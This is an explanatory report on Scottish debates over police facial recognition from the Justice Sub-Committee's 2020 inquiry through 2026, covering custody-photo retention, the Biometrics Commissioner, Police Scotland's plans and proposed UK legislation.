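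Others who wanted a moratorium gave conditions for ending it. Purshouse wanted the police to show clear uses for the technology, demographic bias to be properly addressed, and regulation to keep its use proportionate. Elizabeth Aston of Edinburgh Napier University wanted a long process of research and public debate first. The Scottish Human Rights Commission, Open Rights Group and Big Brother Watch also supported a pause, although Ferris's objection would remain after it ended. In July 2019 the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee had called for a UK-wide moratorium, with no further trials until there was legislation.

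Denham preferred a statutory code of practice and asked the UK Government to consider one "at the earliest opportunity". Lawless wanted a code and an independent Biometrics Commissioner in place before any live use. Police Scotland and the Scottish Police Authority welcomed both proposals.

In Scotland, a moratorium and a code would have had the same immediate effect, because Police Scotland had already said it would wait for the Commissioner. But once a code existed, the force could use the technology by following it, whereas under Purshouse's moratorium it would first have to show that the technology was worth using and that its bias was under control. Recent results from London go some way towards meeting those conditions, but they do not address Ferris's objection to scanning everyone.

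### Photographs the police already hold

Witnesses debated live facial recognition, which Police Scotland did not use, but the force was already searching stored photographs by face. Sloan said that officers photograph people they have arrested and charged, and store the pictures in the national custody system. The force then copies them to its Criminal History System and from there to the UK-wide Police National Database (PND). If a court acquits the person, the force deletes the picture from the Criminal History System and, as close to the same time as possible, from the PND.

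No Scottish law requires the police to delete photographs when they delete DNA and fingerprints, but Sloan said that Police Scotland did so voluntarily. The practice did not cover the computer systems inherited from the eight older forces, and he confirmed that these still held pictures of innocent people. Macdonald explained that the old systems could delete images only in bulk, which he did not think practical.

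Police Scotland held more than a million custody images in March 2018, a total that includes images of people with convictions. In their joint submission, Open Rights Group and Big Brother Watch said that the force had introduced a policy in 2017 of removing images after six months, but had kept its earlier ones. The government's advisory group had found that the new custody system should be able to pick out and remove photographs of unconvicted people, but that the force had not changed its retention policies.

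The pictures on the old systems were not uploaded to the Police National Database (PND), so officers could not find them through its face search. The unconvicted people whose pictures they could find there came mostly from outside Scotland. Most forces in England and Wales uploaded every custody photograph, including those of people never charged, and kept most of them indefinitely. Purshouse estimated that the PND held hundreds of thousands of images of unconvicted people, and possibly millions.

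The High Court had ruled in 2012 that the police's rules for keeping such images were disproportionate and therefore unlawful. Police were keeping pictures of unconvicted people for at least six years, and the judges were concerned about the stigma, especially for children. The Home Office responded by letting unconvicted people apply for deletion. Purshouse said few did because the policy was not widely publicised. Anna Bobak told MSPs that technical problems also made images difficult to delete.

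Police Scotland could therefore follow its own deletion rules and still match a CCTV picture with someone whose photograph another force should have deleted. Sloan acknowledged that this could happen. Tatora Mukushi of the Scottish Human Rights Commission warned that an investigation that relied on an unlawfully held image "would then be suspect".

In 2016 HMICS found that Police Scotland's use of the face search was "very limited and selective", and was satisfied that it was appropriate. But HMICS knew of no external checks on how the force used the PND in general. The Sub-Committee had much stronger grounds for concern about the stored photographs than about live recognition, because the police admitted to holding them and a court had already ruled against a similar practice.

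MSPs also asked about Suspect Search, software that Glasgow City Council had added to its CCTV system in 2014 but never used. The software tracks people across cameras by their whole appearance rather than their faces, so rules that covered only facial recognition would not apply to it. The council planned to give Police Scotland access after completing a data protection assessment.

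## What the report demanded and what happened next

### A verdict on the software then available

In February 2020, the Sub-Committee listed what police, regulators and ministers had to do before anyone decided to introduce live facial recognition. Several witnesses had asked for a ban or a moratorium, but its report recommended neither. MSPs wrote that there "would be no justifiable basis" for Police Scotland to invest in technology with known racial and gender bias and "unacceptably high levels of inaccuracy". They were judging the software then on sale, which they called "currently not fit for use".

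MSPs also wrote that using live facial recognition on people at "peaceful protests, concerts or sporting events" was neither necessary nor proportionate. This finding depended less than the others on the quality of the software, and it became relevant again in 2026, when trouble at a football match revived the subject.

The report endorsed Police Scotland's existing pause on live facial recognition and added conditions for ending it. Police Scotland had told the inquiry in writing that it would wait for the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner Bill before introducing the technology. At the hearing on 16 January 2020, Duncan Sloan added that the force did not intend "at this point in time" to trial it. The Sub-Committee welcomed this position in its report four weeks later.

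Sloan's response to the report was consistent with what he had told MSPs. According to the BBC, he said the force was keeping "a watching brief" on the trials in England and Wales and promised "a robust programme of public consultation" before it used the technology. He also thought that any use would be targeted rather than widespread. Lynn Brown of the SPA told The Herald that the authority's board would consider the recommendations and reply in due course.

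### Rewriting the strategy

The Sub-Committee said that if Police Scotland no longer meant to introduce live facial recognition by 2026, the SPA should say so when it reviewed the *Policing 2026* strategy in 2020. If the force still meant to introduce it, the strategy should specify the type of technology, why police needed it and the limits on its use. The Sub-Committee also said the SPA should re-examine the impact assessment that had predicted only positive effects.

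Brown said the report would form part of a consultation on refreshing the strategy, which was already open and would run until 2 March 2020. This is direct evidence that the report fed into official work. Its link to most later events is harder to establish, because much of what MSPs asked for was already under way or promised.

Facial recognition was back in the force's plans by 2024. Biometric Update's *FRT, AI, body cams in the plan for Police Scotland by 2027* described a three-year business plan from the Chief Constable, Jo Farrell, with more than 130 milestones due by March 2027. Police Scotland and the SPA's forensic services then drafted a separate biometrics strategy and consulted the public on it until 1 March 2026. The draft covers how they collect, keep and use biometric data, according to Biometric Update's *Scottish police invite public feedback on law enforcement use of biometric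 tech*. A biometrics strategy is a better place to define limits than the two imagined scenes in *Policing 2026*.

### A commissioner and a code, but no specific law

MSPs asked the justice secretary to ensure "a robust legal and regulatory basis" for live facial recognition. On the police side, Sloan had told the inquiry that the force "would welcome a legal framework", and Brown had called a clear legal basis "essential".

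Parliament passed the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner Act later in 2020. The Act created an independent commissioner, a post that Brian Plastow now holds, and provided for a statutory code of practice on how police acquire, keep, use and dispose of biometric data. HMICS had recommended a commissioner in 2016, and the Scottish Government had introduced the Bill in May 2019, more than four months before the Sub-Committee called for evidence, so the inquiry did not produce this law. The government was already setting up an independent group on emerging technologies in policing, which Sloan expected to consider facial recognition.

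The Act gave Scotland an overseer but did not specify when police may scan a crowd. Plastow's latest annual report warns that no Scottish legislation covers live facial recognition. *Live facial recognition under ‘active consideration’ for football disorder* (O'Sullivan, 2026) reports that any "UK policing body" using it in Scotland would therefore be outside his oversight. "UK policing body" probably refers to UK-wide forces such as British Transport Police, since ministers say that Police Scotland must follow the Commissioner's code.

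William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner for England and Wales, doubts that the code is adequate even for Police Scotland. In *Scotland in 'perilous position' over police use of facial recognition tech* (O'Sullivan, 2026), he says that whether the code covers live facial recognition "is still to be determined", and calls the code "a poor substitute for primary legislation", meaning an Act of Parliament.

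Scotland's national CCTV strategy dates from 2011, whereas England and Wales have a surveillance camera code that covers live facial recognition. In September 2026, Plastow called for a new Scottish strategy (Liang, 2026, *Scotland's biometrics commissioner calls for new public surveillance strategy*).

### The national conversation

The Sub-Committee wanted Police Scotland to demonstrate public consent before introducing the technology. In June 2024 the force began a "national conversation" with the SPA and the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner. This fulfilled both the Sub-Committee's demand and the force's own commitment, since Sloan had told MSPs before they reported that Police Scotland would welcome a wider public debate.

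Police Scotland surveyed the public and invited written comments. About 60% of survey respondents were "somewhat or very comfortable" with live facial recognition in each of three situations police described, according to Biometric Update's *Scottish public split over use of live facial recognition by Police Scotland*. But people who sent written comments said that police should not use it. Jack Coulson of Big Brother Watch has since said that almost half of Scots would feel uncomfortable with its use.

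These results can be reconciled. In 2019 the Ada Lovelace Institute found that people accept facial recognition more readily when they see a clear benefit, and asking about a particular situation makes the benefit clear. People who write comments may also hold stronger views than those who only tick a box. The survey is therefore fair evidence that a majority might accept certain limited uses. It is weaker evidence of general consent, because the police chose the situations and about four in ten people were not comfortable even with those.

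Senior officers were not neutral about the outcome. Steven Johnson, an assistant chief constable, told The Times that he would introduce the technology "tomorrow".

### The decision of August 2025

On 21 August 2025 chief officers told the SPA's board that they had decided "to move ahead with the future use of LFR", according to the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Police Scotland confirms intentions on future use of Live Facial Recognition* (2025). They said they would take time to understand the technology and the scrutiny it would need. FutureScot's *Police Scotland to press ahead with live facial recognition technology* reported that Plastow had advised that police could use it where this was lawful, effective and ethical. Deputy Chief Constable Jane Connors told the board that the force had a positive duty to use new technology, but understood that people needed reassurance.

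In September the force said it would focus on three possible uses, including policing the night-time economy and finding vulnerable or missing people. This partly met the Sub-Committee's demand that police define what the technology was for.

Police Scotland had decided to work towards using live facial recognition (LFR), but the announcement did not commit the force to using it, and the SPA had not approved it. Alasdair Hay, the SPA's vice chair, said in early 2026 that "no decision has been made regarding the implementation or otherwise of LFR". Biometric Update's *Police Scotland plans LFR business case* reported that the force would first write a business case and consult again.

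Hours before the board met, the UK's equalities regulator warned that the technology could have a "chilling effect" on privacy and freedom of assembly, according to Holyrood's *Police Scotland planning to introduce live facial recognition amid human rights row*. Within a week, 14 rights and racial justice organisations condemned the decision in a statement that also cited the regulator's view that current police use was unlawful (Big Brother Watch, *Rights and equalities groups condemn Police Scotland’s decision*, 2025). That legal argument is weaker since the High Court upheld the Metropolitan Police's policy in April 2026.

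The Scottish National Party (SNP), which forms the Scottish Government, also objected. A motion for its conference proposed that Scotland should not allow live facial recognition until the Scottish Parliament had passed primary legislation, according to Biometric Update's *Scottish police confirm live facial recognition plans* (2025). The conference later passed a resolution opposing the technology.

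Ministers were more open to the technology than their party. In September 2025 the justice secretary urged Farrell to consult extensively and introduce it in careful phases, "supported by robust legal frameworks", according to the Scottish Government minutes of their meeting. The Sub-Committee's 2020 report had also demanded a robust legal basis, though it is unclear whether the justice secretary was following it.

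### Checks before buying anything

Police Scotland had bought its cyber kiosks before assessing them, so the Sub-Committee wanted live facial recognition to be assessed first. It told the SPA to ensure that the effects on human rights, equality, communities, data protection and security were assessed, and to publish the assessments. The SPA was also to study the lawsuits in England and Wales and work out how to avoid similar ones. The Biometrics Commissioner was to consider any plan before the SPA approved it.

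So far Police Scotland seems to have kept to that order. In response to a 2025 freedom of information request, it said it was neither using nor testing live facial recognition software, and held no information on contracts or costs for it. Any proposal will need a business case and the SPA's approval. It should also go through what Webster calls the SPA's "Rights Respecting Pathway", a review process for new technology. He said for the process to be purposeful, live facial recognition "would have to go through many hoops".

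The value of this process depends on how independent the SPA is. It wrote *Policing 2026* jointly with Police Scotland, and was also supposed to scrutinise the force's work under that strategy. MSPs asked Brown in 2020 whether this was a conflict of interest. She replied that the strategy was the SPA's, and accepted that its dual role needed "more clarity". This makes it a useful safeguard for a commissioner to see the plan first, but Plastow only advises the SPA, which still makes the decision.

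A business case will also have to address a practical objection from the police. The Scottish Police Federation, which supported facial recognition in its evidence to the inquiry, has since warned that there would be "little point" in spending millions of pounds on the live form unless officers gain new powers to remove face coverings. Scottish Legal News' *Police call for powers to remove face coverings* reported that the Federation wants to use the powers on people suspected of involvement in crime, violence or serious disorder. Such powers would raise further questions of rights, which the Sub-Committee did not consider.

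### Searching stored photographs

On retrospective facial recognition, the Sub-Committee asked the Scottish Government whether it would legislate on police photographs. It asked Police Scotland for a timetable for deleting pictures of innocent people from its old computer systems. It also wanted the SPA to review the force's use of the Police National Database, including the consequences if officers relied on an image that another force held illegally.

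Plastow and HMICS, rather than the SPA, published a joint review of retrospective use in 2025. They found that a "sizeable portion" of custody images police took between 2019 and 2024 were unusable for facial recognition, according to Biometric Update's *Poor quality images hold Scottish police facial recognition matches to 2%*. The review made four recommendations, which Police Scotland said it would consider.

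The 2% match rate suggests that the searches rarely help, although poor photographs may not be the only cause. A search also fails if the suspect has never been in custody or the CCTV picture is too blurred. Better photographs would make the searches more useful, but would not settle whether police may lawfully keep them, which was the Sub-Committee's main concern.

Police Scotland plans to join the early phase of a UK-wide roll-out of retrospective facial search that starts in 2026/27. The Home Office says independent tests found its new algorithm for these searches highly accurate and free of bias, and that forces can introduce it from 2027. The Sub-Committee never received an answer on bias, but Police Scotland will have one if it adopts this algorithm.

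The force also proposes a three-month pilot of BriefCam, software that searches recorded CCTV, on cameras covering Marischal College in Aberdeen. BriefCam can match both objects and faces, but the proposal excludes faces. The case resembles Suspect Search in Glasgow, which MSPs asked the SPA to review. It also shows a weakness in relying on checks before purchase, because a force that already has software that can recognise faces might be able to start using that function without buying anything.

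### Football brings back the live form

On 8 March 2026 Rangers played Celtic at Ibrox in Glasgow in a Scottish Cup quarter-final. People invaded the pitch, assaulted others and set off pyrotechnics, even though police had deployed more than 550 officers. In his annual report that August, Craig Naylor, the head of HMICS, called the match a turning point for Scottish football. He suggested that police consider facial recognition to identify people whom courts had banned from matches, according to Modern Scot's *Police Scotland Reconsiders Facial Recognition Six Years…* (2026).

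During the inquiry, Gill Imery, the previous head of HMICS, told MSPs that live facial recognition could carry out "mass screening surveillance of thousands of citizens", with potentially profound consequences for privacy and human rights. But Naylor later urged Police Scotland to "be ambitious". In Big Brother Watch's *Campaigners slam Scottish police watchdog’s demands for more facial recognition* (2026), Coulson objected that Naylor had "no democratic right" to treat the technology as inevitable.

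Enforcing football banning orders is among the better uses of live facial recognition. A court has already barred the people on the watchlist from matches, and police know when and where to look for them. Naylor also argued that large football operations take officers away from other communities. A camera that picked out banned fans at the gate might reduce the number of officers needed.

But police would still scan thousands of fans at a sporting event, which the Sub-Committee had called unnecessary and disproportionate. They would also have to show why less intrusive methods would not work, and Naylor himself proposed several, including better stewarding, stricter enforcement of banning orders and limits on spectator numbers. An independent review for the Scottish Football Association found serious failures in planning and communication at Ibrox, which cameras would not have fixed. A watchlist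 of banned fans would also miss anyone causing trouble for the first time.

Farrell discussed Naylor's suggestion with Neil Gray, the justice secretary, on 20 August 2026. According to the minutes, which the Scottish Government published on 12 October, she said that Police Scotland was giving live facial recognition "active consideration". She noted that other UK forces and Border Force used it, and acknowledged the ethical issues. The minutes record no reply from Gray and no approval for any deployment.

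Modern Scot recalled the Sub-Committee's verdict in its headline about the meeting. But in the published accounts of what she told Gray, Farrell referred to the national conversation and to practice elsewhere, not to the conditions MSPs had set in 2020.

Assistant Chief Constable David Ferry said a demonstration of current technology would take place in November 2026 and inform any submission to the SPA. Force insiders described it to O'Sullivan as an "internal demo" that would not affect the public. No public account of it appears to have emerged by early December. Such a demonstration could help officers understand the equipment, but it would reveal little about how the system performs in a Scottish crowd.

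### Who should set the limits

The Scottish Government regards deployment as "an operational matter" for the Chief Constable, subject to the SPA's scrutiny. It says Police Scotland must comply with data protection law, the European Convention on Human Rights and the Biometrics Commissioner's code. On this view, existing rules are sufficient, and ministers should not direct how the police use a particular tool.

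Computer Weekly's *Scottish minister clarifies police facial-recognition approach* (2026) reported that a June 2026 letter from Gray to Plastow set out the government's intention to ensure that police use was lawful before any deployment. This was not a promise of a new Act, although the letter could give that impression. In October a government spokesperson again listed the existing laws and the code as the conditions for deployment, which suggests that ministers think police can use the technology lawfully without further legislation.

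Plastow disagrees, and O'Sullivan (2026) reported in *Scotland's biometrics commissioner renews call for legislation* that he repeated his call in September. But he also advises Parliament that Police Scotland should have "proportionate and equitable access" to the technology in future.

Webster also expects Police Scotland to use live facial recognition eventually and thinks the police should make the best use of new technology. He accepts that ministers have described the current law accurately: "There is nothing to stop Police Scotland procuring the equipment and using it." But he objects that, without an Act, the force itself would decide what counts as necessary and proportionate. Joe Purshouse made a similar point to MSPs in 2019. He described a pattern in which police adopt a technology and "try to guess what the limits are", then face lawsuits while regulation catches up. He said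 it was Parliament's job to set the limits first.

The Metropolitan Police won in court with its own detailed policy, which helps the ministers' case. But a chief constable can rewrite a policy without a vote in Parliament, so whether Scotland needs an Act depends partly on whether the aim is to make police use lawful or to let elected politicians decide how far it should go. The Sub-Committee wanted both, as it asked for a robust legal basis and thought politicians could play "a key role" in determining whether the public consented.

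On 4 November 2026 the UK Government announced plans for a law in England and Wales under which police could use facial recognition only when they believed wanted people might be in an area. Forces would have to use technology that had passed independent tests for bias by age, gender and race. A new watchdog could ask a court to stop a force that broke the rules, according to the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026). Police and private businesses would have separate statutory codes.

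Several of these measures resemble what the Sub-Committee had asked for, including its call to regulate private companies. The UK Government presents them as the result of its own consultation, which ran from December 2025 to February 2026. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) also draws on a survey of 3,920 adults in England and Wales.

Webster warned that Scotland could become one of the few countries in Europe without primary legislation on police use of such technology. He pointed to research from the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights. It concluded that the AI Act alone is not enough, and that any EU country planning to use live facial recognition must also pass a national law.

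The plan for England and Wales is still incomplete, however. Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plan in *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), published on 17 November, but asked how the law would measure necessity and proportionality and whether the watchdog would have enough money. The UK Government had not yet put before Parliament the Police Reform Bill, which is to contain the new rules.
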